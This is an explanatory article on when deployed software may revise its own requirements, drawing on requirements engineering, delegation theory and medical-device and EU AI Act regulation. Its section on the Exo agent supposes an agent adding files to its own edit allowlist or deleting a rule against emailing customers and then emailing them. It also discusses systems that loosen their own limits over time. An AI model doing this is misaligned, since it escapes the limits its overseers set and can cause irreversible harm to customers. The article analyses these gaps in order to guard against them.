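# When a deployed system should be allowed to revise its own operating requirements

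## What it means for a system to revise its own requirements

An operating requirement is a statement of what must be true in the world when a system works as intended. For example, a car must keep a certain distance from the car ahead, a robot must finish a delivery within ten minutes, and a software agent must edit only the files on an approved list. Engineers normally settle these requirements before a system goes into service and change them afterwards by issuing a new version. Since the 1990s, researchers on self-adaptive systems (software that adjusts itself while it runs) have asked how much of this work the running system can do itself. A system that revised its own requirements would detect that one no longer fits, work out a replacement and put it into force.

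*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe, Garlan and Kang, 2024) gives an example. An unmanned underwater vehicle follows a pipeline along the seabed and inspects it. Whenever it loses sight of the pipeline, it must regain sight within 5 seconds by diving closer. When the water turns murky and a fast dive becomes dangerous, the software raises the limit to 15 seconds, so the vehicle can descend slowly or wait before it dives. When the water clears, the limit returns to 5. The designer has set 15 seconds as the longest acceptable limit, and a solver on the vehicle picks a value between 5 and 15, so the limit might be 7 at some point. The researchers tested this only in a simulator.

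### Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

The vehicle's software cannot bring about "sight of the pipeline" directly. It can read sensors and command thrusters, and the rest depends on water, currents and the position of the pipe. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, built a framework around this gap. A requirement, for Jackson, is a condition on the environment, the part of the world outside the machine. A specification is a precise statement of how the machine must behave, and it mentions only what the machine can sense or control. Domain assumptions (Jackson's term is "environment assertions") connect the two: they are statements about the environment that must hold if the machine's behavior is to meet the requirement. Jackson writes the relation as

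E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson worked the framework out together with Pamela Zave, who sums up their joint paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) by calling the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

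Jackson's own example is a lift with the requirement that the car stops at the floor. The machine can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor that turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. Once the motor is off, the car coasts up another 8 inches. A machine that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches, the machine still cuts the motor at the right signal and fully satisfies its specification, but passengers face a step of nearly 4 inches. Satisfying the specification no longer guarantees that the requirement is met, because that deduction assumed an 8-inch coast.

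An airliner accident followed the same pattern in 1993, when Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. The requirement was roughly that reverse thrust and spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) should be available to help with braking once the aircraft had landed, and not before. No sensor detects landing directly, so the software had to infer it from other signs. According to an account published by the University of Bielefeld, the A320's logic accepted either of two: both main wheels on the ground, or one main wheel on the ground and turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. The domain assumption was that an aircraft would show at least one of these signs soon after landing.

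The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994), in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, used the flight recorder to reconstruct the landing of Flight 2904. The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and came in about 20 knots fast, with a strong tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 meters past the start of the runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left gear did not register contact until 9 seconds later, at 1,525 meters. The spoilers and reversers then deployed at once, but the wheel brakes did not engage for about 4 more seconds because the wheels first had to spin up on a runway covered with water. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and two people died.

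The software worked as specified. Speed and lift kept it from detecting one sign of landing, and water under the tires hindered detection of the other. This logic does not fully explain the accident, however. The Commission also faulted the crew for accepting a tailwind above the permitted limit and for braking when they should have gone around. It calculated that a landing at that ground speed on standing water needed more runway than Warsaw had, so earlier braking might still have ended in an overrun.

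The requirement in the Warsaw accident was sound, because reverse thrust should still be unavailable in flight. The specification should be revised instead, to use a better sign that the aircraft has landed.

Sometimes the requirement itself is at fault. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's essay on Jackson's framework, gives the example of a car whose automatic handbrake is required to release whenever the engine speeds up. The purpose is to free the car when the driver wants to start. But engines also speed up when the air conditioner comes on, so a parked car's handbrake can release on a hot day even though every sensor is working and the specification is fully satisfied. In this form of misfit, the requirement as written no longer serves its purpose. In the other form, illustrated by the underwater vehicle, the requirement still describes what everyone wants, but the vehicle can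 no longer meet it in present conditions.

Van Lamsweerde's distinction between requirements and facts about the world limits what any revision can do. Engineers can negotiate a requirement, weaken it or find an alternative to it, but they cannot negotiate facts. Between the two are hypotheses, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°", which hold for now but may stop holding. A system that finds a hypothesis false has to correct its assumptions about the world before considering whether the requirement should change.

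### Four changes that people call adaptation

The word "adaptation" covers changes that differ a good deal in what they do to the requirement.

A system often changes only its behavior while its requirements stay fixed. Bencomo, Grace and Sawyer, in *Revisiting the Relationship between Software Architecture and Requirements*, describe GridStix, a network of river sensors that predicts floods. While the river is calm, GridStix measures the flow with a single node and sends data by the route that uses the least energy. In an emergency, when water and debris may knock out nodes, it switches to cameras on several nodes and to a network layout that better survives losing some of them. The goal of predicting floods never changes, nor do the three qualities the designers also wanted: accuracy, fault tolerance and low energy use. The priorities among these qualities shift with the state of the river,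 but the designers worked them out beforehand, so GridStix does not revise its own requirements.

A parameter that follows a fixed rule is harder to classify. Suppose a car must stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which means a gap of 40 meters at 20 meters per second and 60 meters at 30 meters per second. The requirement changes with the car's speed if it is written in meters but stays constant if it is written in seconds, even though the car behaves identically. One reasonable test is whether a reviewer could have known the values in advance. Whoever approved the two-second rule could have calculated the gap for every speed before the car left the factory, so the car is applying a requirement rather than revising it.

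A system that learns part of a requirement from data can revise that requirement without changing its wording. *SACRE* (Zavala, Franch and colleagues, 2018) divides a requirement into an expected behavior, such as "activate the windshield wiper", and the context in which it applies, such as "when it is raining". The software leaves the behavior alone and relearns from sensor data which readings count as the context. The requirement then covers different situations, which a reviewer could not have listed in advance.

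By the same test, the underwater vehicle revises its requirement. Its designer approved the end points, 5 and 15 seconds, but the limit in force depends on what a solver predicts from the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The solver is also a fixed rule, though a complicated one, so the difference between following a rule and revising a requirement is a matter of degree. The less a reviewer could foresee of the requirements that will apply, the more the system is setting them in the reviewer's place.

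When the vehicle extends its time limit, it weakens the requirement. One requirement is weaker than another if it allows every behavior the other allows, and some more. A vehicle that regains sight of the pipe after 4 seconds meets both the original limit and the weaker one, while a vehicle that needs 12 seconds meets only the weaker one. Chu and Garlan treat strengthening as the same operation in reverse. A system weakens its requirements to degrade gracefully in bad conditions and strengthens them to recover. They handle a failing thruster in the same way, by lowering the required thrust from 100 newtons to, say, 50.

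Rewriting replaces the requirement with one of a different kind. Chu and Garlan mention in passing that in very poor visibility the vehicle might have to float up to the surface where it previously had to dive. A run that obeys either instruction breaks the other, so neither is weaker. The same happens if an AI agent that may edit only the files on a list receives, or writes for itself, a rule that it may edit anything except customer data. Some edits become acceptable and others stop being acceptable. A reviewer who sees a limit go from 5 to 15 knows at least the direction of the change, but a rewrite has no single direction, so someone has to judge the new requirement afresh against its purpose.

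A system revises a requirement when it changes which behaviors count as acceptable in a way that nobody had already specified. It can do this by weakening, strengthening or rewriting the requirement. Changing its behavior under a fixed requirement is not revision, and setting a parameter by a rule is revision only to the extent that the system supplies part of the rule.

### The adaptation loop

Most self-adaptive systems share a basic design, which *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes as one system managing another. The managed system does the job in the world, such as following the pipeline. The managing system oversees it in a four-step loop. It monitors the managed system and its surroundings, analyzes whether the goals are being met and what the options are if they are not, plans a change, and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared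 store of knowledge, and engineers usually abbreviate the loop and this store to MAPE-K.

In the underwater vehicle, an event detector monitors for events such as a drop in visibility or the loss of a thruster. A requirement evaluator then searches for a requirement that the vehicle can meet, based on the event, the vehicle's current state, the current requirement and a model of how the surroundings respond to the vehicle's actions. A planner works out the actions needed to meet that requirement, and the vehicle carries them out.

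In a conventional loop, the requirement is an input. The analysis step compares the world with the requirement, and if it finds a gap, later steps change the system's behavior to close it. In Chu and Garlan's loop, the requirement is also an output, so the system can close a gap either by improving its behavior or by lowering the requirement. If it lowers the requirement, the analysis step uses the new one on the next pass. Temporal logic can express in numbers how much difference this makes.

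### Temporal logic and robustness

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. Chu and Garlan use signal temporal logic, a version for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or thrust. Two of its operators are enough to follow most of the work on revision. "Always", with the interval from 0 to 1 second, means that a condition holds at every moment of the next second. "Eventually", with the interval from 0 to 5 seconds, means that it holds at one moment or more within the next five. The vehicle's requirement becomes:

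visibility < 20 m ⇒ eventually[0, 5] (distance to pipe < 10 m)

If visibility falls below 20 meters, the vehicle must be within 10 meters of the pipe at some point in the next 5 seconds. To weaken the requirement, the software increases the 5-second limit and changes nothing else.

The formula relies on the domain assumption that a vehicle within 10 meters of the pipe can see it, but does not mention seeing the pipe. If the water is too murky for that assumption to hold, the vehicle could satisfy the formula at either limit without seeing the pipe.

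A recorded run either satisfies such a formula or violates it. Signal temporal logic also defines a number, called robustness, for how far the run was from the borderline, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For a simple threshold, robustness at a given moment is the margin above or below the threshold. For "always", robustness is the smallest margin in the interval, because one bad moment violates the formula, and for "eventually" it is the largest, because one good moment satisfies it.

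Take the requirement that thrust stay above 100 newtons throughout the next second. Chu and Garlan consider a vehicle that delivers 110 newtons at the start of the second and 80 at the end:

min(110 − 100, 80 − 100) = min(10, −20) = −20

The vehicle has violated the requirement by 20 newtons. If the software now lowers the threshold to 70, the same two readings give:

min(110 − 70, 80 − 70) = min(40, 10) = 10

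The vehicle satisfies the requirement with 10 newtons to spare. Chu and Garlan call the difference of 30 between the two results the degree of weakening, and their method is designed to keep it as small as conditions allow.

The thruster produced the same force in both calculations. A log showing that a system met its requirements all month therefore means little unless it also records which version of each requirement was in force. Chu and Garlan dealt with this in their experiments by scoring each run on its robustness against the weakest version of the requirement that the designer would accept. They generated 100 random scenarios and scored each run from the start of the trouble until the vehicle again satisfied its strictest requirement. The version used for scoring stayed fixed even when the software changed the requirement in force, so the software could not improve its score merely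 by loosening its own limit.

### How the idea developed

Work on the subject began with checking requirements. Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed requirements monitoring in 1995. *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the monitoring research of that period as a way to diagnose violations caused by a changed environment or an invalid assumption. It credits the earliest definition of self-adaptive software to Robert Laddaga. Under that definition, the software changes its behavior when it is not accomplishing what it is "intended to do", but the intention stays the same. In the 2000s, Paul Horn of IBM brought the field a larger audience by coining the term autonomic computing for software that configures, repairs, protects and optimizes itself.

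In 2005 Daniel Berry, Betty Cheng and Ji Zhang distinguished four levels of requirements work for a system that adapts. Humans do the work at most of these levels, but at one the running system does it, when it determines that conditions call for a different behavior and selects one.

Around 2010 the ambition grew to building systems that reason about their own requirements while they run. Bencomo, Grace and Sawyer call this requirements reflection, a term they borrow from Anthony Finkelstein. Bencomo and colleagues say such a system would need a model of its requirements that it can inspect and alter, linked to the software so that a change in either shows up in the other. They present this as a vision. GridStix could not accept a new requirement while running, and RELAX, a language for marking which requirements may change, was still in development.

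Working examples of systems that revise their own requirements were slow to appear. Yang and colleagues reviewed 109 papers from 2003 to 2013 and found that "requirements-driven runtime adaptation" was the most studied activity, but that label covers changing behavior to meet a requirement as well as changing the requirement. A search by Zavala and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They began with 364 papers cited in the field's main surveys, added others, and ended with four approaches comparable to their own. Three of these alter the rules by which a system adapts, and only one, an earlier project by members of the same team, alters requirements. One person did most of the sorting and the criteria were narrow, so the true count in 2018 was probably higher, but not by much.

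Language models have since widened what a system could do to a requirement. In a December 2024 roadmap, Li and colleagues identify possible uses for them at every step of the loop. In monitoring, they can turn raw logs into structured data. In analysis and planning, they can reason over documents written in ordinary language, or divide a decision among several model-based agents with different roles. They can also infer users' preferences from feedback and explain a planned change to a human supervisor. Much of the roadmap surveys potential uses, because the main venues on self-adaptive systems had published little on the subject and Li and colleagues had to collect evidence from neighboring fields.

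The solver on the underwater vehicle can only change numbers in a formula that a designer wrote. When it changes a time limit or a thrust threshold, anyone can tell whether the new number is looser or stricter than the old one. With a language model, a running system can also rewrite the requirement as a new sentence, but then no simple comparison shows whether the requirement has become looser or stricter.

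## Deciding in advance which requirements may change and how far

Before the underwater vehicle was deployed, its designer decided that the time limit for regaining sight of the pipeline could change but could never exceed 15 seconds. Decisions like this define a permitted range, the set of changes to a requirement that someone approved before deployment. Some requirements have no range because the law fixes them. For the others, designers need a way to record what may change and a basis for deciding how far.

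### Marking requirements in RELAX

Engineers usually write requirements as sentences containing the word "shall", which apply at all times. When a network fails or a sensor breaks, the system may be unable to satisfy all of them at once, and the document doesn't show which should give way. *RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) proposed a language for marking those requirements in advance.

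The engineer takes the "shall" sentences one at a time and decides whether each must always hold, as a safety rule must. If so, it is an invariant and stays as written. If not, the engineer writes down what in the environment could interfere with it and how the system would notice. If nothing could interfere, the requirement also stays as written. Otherwise, the engineer adds a RELAX operator to allow the requirement to give way.

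Most of the new operators end in "as possible". AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE and AS LATE AS POSSIBLE loosen a time, AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO loosens a frequency or a quantity, and AS MANY AS POSSIBLE and AS FEW AS POSSIBLE loosen a count. They are defined in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. Whittle and colleagues give the example of "roughly 2". The value 2 fits fully, values below 1.5 or above 2.5 do not fit at all, and the degree changes linearly in between, so 1.75 fits to degree 0.5. For AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, the degree is 1 if the event happens immediately and shrinks the longer it is delayed, but never reaches 0. Unlike robustness, this degree has no threshold that separates satisfaction from violation.

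One of their examples is a smart office that synchronizes the contact lists on Alice's phones and desktop computer. The original requirement is to start when she walks in and repeat every 30 minutes. If the network goes down, the office cannot keep to that schedule, so the engineer rewrites the requirement, roughly as follows:

- **Requirement:** Synchronization shall start AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER Alice arrives, and then recur AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 30 minutes.
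- **ENV** (the facts about the environment that matter): where Alice is, and how much time passes between synchronizations.
- **MON** (what the system can observe): readings from motion sensors and network sensors.
- **REL** (how the observations reveal the facts): motion sensors show where Alice is, and network sensors show the interval.

In Jackson's terms, the REL entry is a domain assumption. It would be false if a cleaner set off the motion sensors. The DEP entry lists the other requirements that a change would help or harm.

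The DEP entry matters more in a larger case, which Whittle and colleagues took from a German research institute's plan for an assisted-living home. Its occupant, Mary, is a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. They worked through six requirements and kept two as invariants. The home must raise an alarm if Mary shows no activity for some hours of the day, and it must respond with as little delay as possible once an alarm goes off. They relaxed the other four. For instance, the fridge must now identify AS MANY food packages AS POSSIBLE instead of all of them. The DEP entry records that this makes Mary's diet plan less reliable but frees resources for the alarm.

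Filling in the MON entry also exposed a gap in the plan, which relied on radio tags to track food. The system would miss packages without tags and could not detect that someone had eaten half of a package, so Whittle and colleagues added cameras and weight sensors. They point out that better sensing sometimes removes the uncertainty altogether, in which case the requirement can stay strict.

The case is a demonstration on paper. Whittle and colleagues chose which requirements were invariant themselves, although they say the people the system serves should make that decision. No industrial partner had yet applied the language independently. Calling a requirement "invariant" also doesn't settle its content. The plan left the number of hours before the alarm "to be determined", and Mary's protection depends on whether that number is two or ten.

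### Scripting the permitted changes

A RELAX operator specifies the direction in which a requirement may change but usually not how far. In *(Requirement) Evolution Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, Souza, Lapouchnian and Mylopoulos (2012) had designers write out the replacement as well. An evolution requirement is a requirement about changing another requirement, such as "if R fails more than N times in a week, replace it with the less demanding R−".

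One test of this idea used a design for an ambulance-dispatch system, drawing on the inquiry into the failed computer system of the London Ambulance Service. One requirement is that ambulances arrive within 8 minutes. Software monitors how often they do, and a rule is broken if the success rate falls two months in a row. A script then allows the software to change "two months" to "three months", at most once a year. If the rule is broken again within the year, the software warns the managers. Another script deals with having more calls than the staff can handle. Hiring more staff would solve the problem, but the software must leave that to management.

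In *Requirements-Driven Software Evolution*, the longer account by Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, the script for the falling success rate tightens one requirement when it loosens another. When the software loosens the rule about the trend, it also raises the share of ambulances that must arrive on time from 75% to 80%, so that a longer decline is acceptable only if it starts from a higher level.

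The longer account lists responses to 16 kinds of failure, and only three of those responses change a requirement. The rest send a warning, hand the problem to a person or adjust the system's settings. So the designers seldom found a requirement they were willing to weaken, even in a design meant to demonstrate changing requirements.

The published simulation follows a failure to register an emergency call. The script's first response is to copy the data already entered, wait 5 seconds and try again. The second attempt also failed, and because the script allows only one retry, the software moved to the next response. It switched off automatic detection of the caller's location, so the staff member has to type it in. The third attempt succeeded, and the software closed the case. In a separate test on requirement models of 100 to 1,000 elements, response time grew in proportion to the size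 of the model.

The simulation shows that software can carry out such a script in the right order, but not that the script is a good one, because a simulator generated both the failures and the success, with no callers or ambulances involved. Souza and colleagues say they did not set out to prove that an adaptive system would have saved the London service. Their software could not handle several failures at once, and designers had to make sure that two scripts never conflicted. If no entry in a script applies, the software aborts, which can mean anything from showing an error message to shutting the system down. A script for ambulance dispatch should therefore always have handing over to a person as its last entry.

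Scripts are easy to review because every replacement requirement exists before deployment. Souza and colleagues note that engineers must have built R, R− and any stricter version before the software can switch between them. A reviewer can read all of them, so the running system adds very little that the reviewer could not have known in advance. However, a script covers only the failures its designers thought of.

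### The objection that flexible requirements mean nothing definite

In *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, Chopra (2012) argues against the whole approach, on the grounds that a requirement is useful only if the people who asked for the system can tell when the system has violated it. "As soon as possible" fails this test. A programmer may take it to mean two minutes, twenty minutes or four hours, and a customer who gets four hours has no grounds for complaint. The programmer has then made a business decision that belonged to the customer. Fuzzy logic makes the phrase formal but not definite, because it yields only a degree of satisfaction, and nobody has established whether the customer would accept a degree of 0.6, or 0.3.

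Chopra also denies that a system can revise its requirements. Engineers build a system to solve the problem stated in its requirements, and a solution cannot reason about the problem it solves. Chopra describes what others call revision as one larger requirement with several modes. In Mary's home, the alarm and fridge rules would both apply in normal operation, and the fridge rule would lapse in abnormal operation. Each mode contains only ordinary requirements, and anyone can check whether the home meets them.

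The first complaint is correct about RELAX's open-ended operators, and the remedy, which Chopra accepts, is to give them limits. A requirement that a room stay between 18 and 24 °C lets a controller choose a temperature, and everyone can still tell when the room is too cold. Whittle and colleagues had done something similar in one of their own examples, where Mary's intake of liquids must be as close as possible to ideal during the day but must reach a fixed minimum by bedtime. The ambulance script is also definite, since anyone can check whether the condition "three months in a row, at most once a year" has been met.

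Modes are a weaker remedy because designers have to list every mode and the conditions that trigger it. Whittle and colleagues created RELAX because they thought nobody could list them all. A range with fixed limits also covers conditions that nobody listed.

Fixing the end points of a range is not quite enough. On Chopra's view, the underwater vehicle's real requirement is 15 seconds, because that is the only limit the designer insists on in all conditions. But then a vehicle that took 15 seconds in clear water would comply, which nobody wanted. To rule that out, the designer has to add a condition that others can check, such as a visibility reading above which the limit must stay at 5 seconds. Once the end points and the conditions are both fixed, the dispute over whether movement inside the range counts as "revision" is largely about words. The remaining disagreement is about how much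 the designer may leave to the system. Chopra's test is a good one for settling this, since it holds that a range has no real limit if no observation could show that the system went too far.

### Protected and editable layers in an AI agent

Designers of AI agents have begun to decide which parts of the software may change and which may not. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that assembles the model's input and carries out its actions. *EXO* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite most of its own harness while it works.

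The Exo system has two layers. The editable layer contains the prompts, the tools, the memory handling and even the procedure for deciding when to make further edits. The protected layer contains a record of everything the agent has done, which the agent can add to but not delete from. It also holds the agent's passwords and other credentials, earlier versions of its stored data, and the controls of the sandbox (the closed-off computing environment in which it acts). The protected layer has about 20,000 lines of code, and the editable layer starts with about 1,000.

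To change its harness, the agent edits the files with the same tools it uses for ordinary work and then requests activation. A separate mechanism, the guardian, builds and checks the new version. If the new version passes, the guardian activates it. Otherwise the old version keeps running. The agent can therefore propose any change to the editable layer but cannot activate one by itself.

This freedom saves money when tasks resemble each other. On a set of everyday software tasks, Exo spent $0.141 per task in the test phase, compared with $0.359 for the same agent without the ability to edit its harness, and both completed 96.9% of the tasks. In an online game where each quest needs different steps, Exo cost $0.28 per point, more than two ordinary agents at $0.24 and $0.21. Most of the edits that Krentsel and colleagues describe changed how the agent worked, for example by combining several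 look-ups into one tool, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would revise a requirement well.

The protection is also limited because, by default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds. Krentsel and colleagues state that passing this check does not guarantee that the new version works correctly or improves on the old one. They suggest stricter guardians, which might test the new version in a copy of the environment or show it to a human for approval, but leave these to future work.

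An agent may be allowed to edit only the files on an approved list. If that list is in the prompt or in an editing tool's code, it is part of the editable layer, so the agent could add files to it, and the default guardian would accept the change as long as the result built. The limit is firm only if something in the protected layer enforces it, for example if the agent's credentials don't open any other files. RELAX separates requirements by whether they must always hold, but Exo separates code by whether the agent needs it to survive a bad edit. A designer who uses Exo therefore still has to decide which requirements are invariants and put them in the protected layer.

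Rules about irreversible actions most need protection from revision. Exo can restore an earlier version of the harness or the sandbox, but it cannot undo effects outside them. If an agent deletes a rule against emailing customers and then emails them, restoring the rule does not recall the messages.

### How wide the permitted range should be

Designers can mark a requirement as changeable, specify its replacements and set conditions for activating them without having any principle for deciding how far the requirement may change. Economists have studied the similar problem of how much discretion a manager should give an employee who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, and Melumad and Shibano developed it further in 1991.

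In the standard model, a setting such as a time limit has a best value θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the system observes θ. Without restrictions, it chooses θ + b, where b is a constant upward bias. The designer has to fix the rules before anyone knows θ, and the designer's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen setting and θ.

One option is to allow no change. The best fixed setting is ½, and the expected loss is

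∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

At the other extreme, the designer lets the system choose freely. It then misses by exactly b every time, and the loss is b².

Between these lies a cap c. The system chooses θ + b as long as that is below c, which happens when θ is below c − b. For higher values of θ it chooses c. The expected loss has one part for each case:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

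= b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

To find the best cap, differentiate with respect to c and set the result to zero:

L′(c) = b² − (1 − c)² = 0, so c = 1 − b

Substituting c = 1 − b into L(c) gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. Intuitively, the best cap is the average of what the designer would want in the cases where the cap applies. Those are the cases where θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1, and the average of θ over that range is 1 − b.

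| Upward lean | Fixed at ½ | Free choice | Capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| b = 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

With a lean of b = 0.1, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the system choose at all, and the cap reduces the remaining loss by 13%. With a lean of 0.3, free choice is worse than a fixed rule, but choice under a cap produces 35% less loss than the fixed rule. Free choice and a fixed rule perform equally well at b = 1/√12, or about 0.29. Above that point, a designer who considers only those two options would forbid all change and lose the benefit of a capped range. At b = ½, the cap has fallen to ½ and the system always chooses it, so the capped range is equivalent to a fixed rule.

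For the underwater vehicle, 0 stands for a limit of 5 seconds and 1 for 15 seconds. If the software tends to choose a limit 1 second too long, the designer should cap it at 14 seconds, and if it tends to choose 3 seconds too long, at 12 seconds. Both caps are below the longest limit that could ever be right. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out that when conditions are bad enough, the designer and the system would both choose a value above the cap. It would then help if the system could refer the decision to a person who can see the water.

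The result depends on knowing how often each value of θ occurs. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and judge each rule by its worst case. For b up to ½, they prove that no fixed range has a worst case better than b², which free choice already achieves. The cap at 1 − b has the same worst case, so a designer who is unsure of the frequencies can adopt it without making the worst case any worse. Choosing the range at random does somewhat better, but the gain is small and nobody could look up the permitted range beforehand. At b = 0.3, their best random rule lowers the worst case from 0.09 to about 0.081.

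When conditions fall into a few distinct kinds, a short list of approved values can work better than a continuous range with a cap. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a lean of 0.1 in which the best setting, on the scale used here, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If the designer allows only those two values, the system picks the right one each time, because a lean of 0.1 is too small to move it from 0.4 to 0.9. The loss is zero, compared with 0.005 under the best cap. This is a point in favor of Chopra's modes.

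The model also assumes that the lean, b, is known and constant. Chu and Garlan's solver looks for the smallest weakening of a requirement that lets the vehicle meet it, so any lean would have to come from errors in the solver's predictions, and a designer could estimate it from test runs. If an agent loosens its own limits over time, b grows and a cap set at deployment becomes too generous. In the extreme case, a system prefers the loosest setting whatever the conditions. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that giving the system a range is then useless, because it always picks the loosest setting allowed and its choice reveals nothing about θ.

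Real systems usually have several settings, and the right range for one can depend on the value of another. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds cases with two settings in which the designer does best to fix their sum and let the system divide it. Separate caps would not keep the sum fixed. For example, a delivery robot might have a fixed total time for two stops and choose how to divide it between them.

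The model makes two further simplifications that matter for safety. It assumes that the system measures θ perfectly, whereas a vehicle in murky water may misjudge the conditions as well as be biased in one direction. It also uses squared error, which penalizes a limit that is 3 seconds too long no more than one that is 3 seconds too short, though the first may wreck the vehicle and the second may only force an unnecessary dive. The derivation extends easily to unequal penalties. If the penalty for overshooting is k times the penalty for undershooting by the same amount, the condition for the best cap becomes kb² = (1 − c)², so c = 1 − b√k. For the vehicle biased toward limits 3 seconds too long, setting k = 4 lowers the cap from 12 seconds to 9.

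## What regulators allow to change after approval

A designer who has decided how far a requirement may change often needs a regulator to agree. Medical devices, industrial machines and driverless cars must pass an official check before people may use them, and the approval covers the product as it was when checked. A manufacturer who changes the product enough must have it checked again. This works for products that change every few years, but a system that revises its own requirements could need a new approval each time it adjusted a limit.

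Some regulators have begun to approve a range of changes in advance, so someone outside the design team may have reviewed that range. Industries differ considerably in how much outside review takes place and how much freedom the range allows.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the application to sell the device. Congress gave these plans a basis in statute in December 2022. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the maker can later carry out the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its guidance for devices that use AI, recommends three parts:

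- **Planned modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining a heart monitor's software so that it raises fewer false alarms.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, validate and implement each change, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

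The guidance covers both changes that software implements automatically and changes that staff implement by hand, so a device could in principle alter itself under a plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

Under the protocol, an FDA reviewer approves the test that each change will have to pass, because the retrained software and its final settings don't exist yet. A reviewer of the ambulance-dispatch script, by contrast, could read every replacement requirement, and a reviewer of the underwater vehicle could see both end points of its time limit. Approving a test suits software that learns, since nobody can predict its settings, but the plan then protects patients only as well as the test does.

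A change outside the plan follows the ordinary rules, and the maker needs a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A plan also cannot give a device a new intended use. An FDA discussion paper from 2019 gave the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Lowering its rate of false alarms could be a planned change. If the maker later found that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review to advertise it for that purpose.

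Caption Guidance, which coaches nurses and other non-specialists through taking ultrasound images of the heart, is one authorized device with a change control plan. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before the statute, and later drew attention to the manufacturer's use of the plan for future modifications. According to the FDA, the manufacturer makes those modifications, so Caption Guidance is not an example of a device revising its own requirements.

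### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes planned in advance. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

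Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, with an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider (usually the developer) determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

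The exception resembles the FDA's plan, but often there is no equivalent of the FDA's reviewer. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment, because changes within that scope don't require reassessment later. The provider therefore both sets the scope and benefits from making it broad, although authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards.

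Schnurr uses a recruitment example to show that the threshold for a substantial modification is ambiguous, which can make small changes hard to classify. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the personnel department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's settings menu. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks to applicants may shift. A running system could easily revise a requirement like a cut-off score, so the ambiguity matters for self-revision too.

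Approving each system separately can also miss the effects of one system's revision on another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to monitor patients on the ward afterwards. The ward system raises an alarm sooner for patients the first system rated high-risk and allows larger changes in those rated low-risk, so that nurses get fewer needless alarms. The first vendor then recalibrates its software on newer patient data, as its approved plan allows, which makes the software more accurate for elderly patients. That update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system's vendor tested its alarms with the old ratings, so they may now work worse even though they haven't changed. In Jackson's terms, the permitted update has broken a domain assumption of the ward system.

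Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But an AI agent with access to a firm's files and tools might start contributing to hiring decisions even though no one deployed it for that. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behavior, and suggests that further guidance may be needed. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

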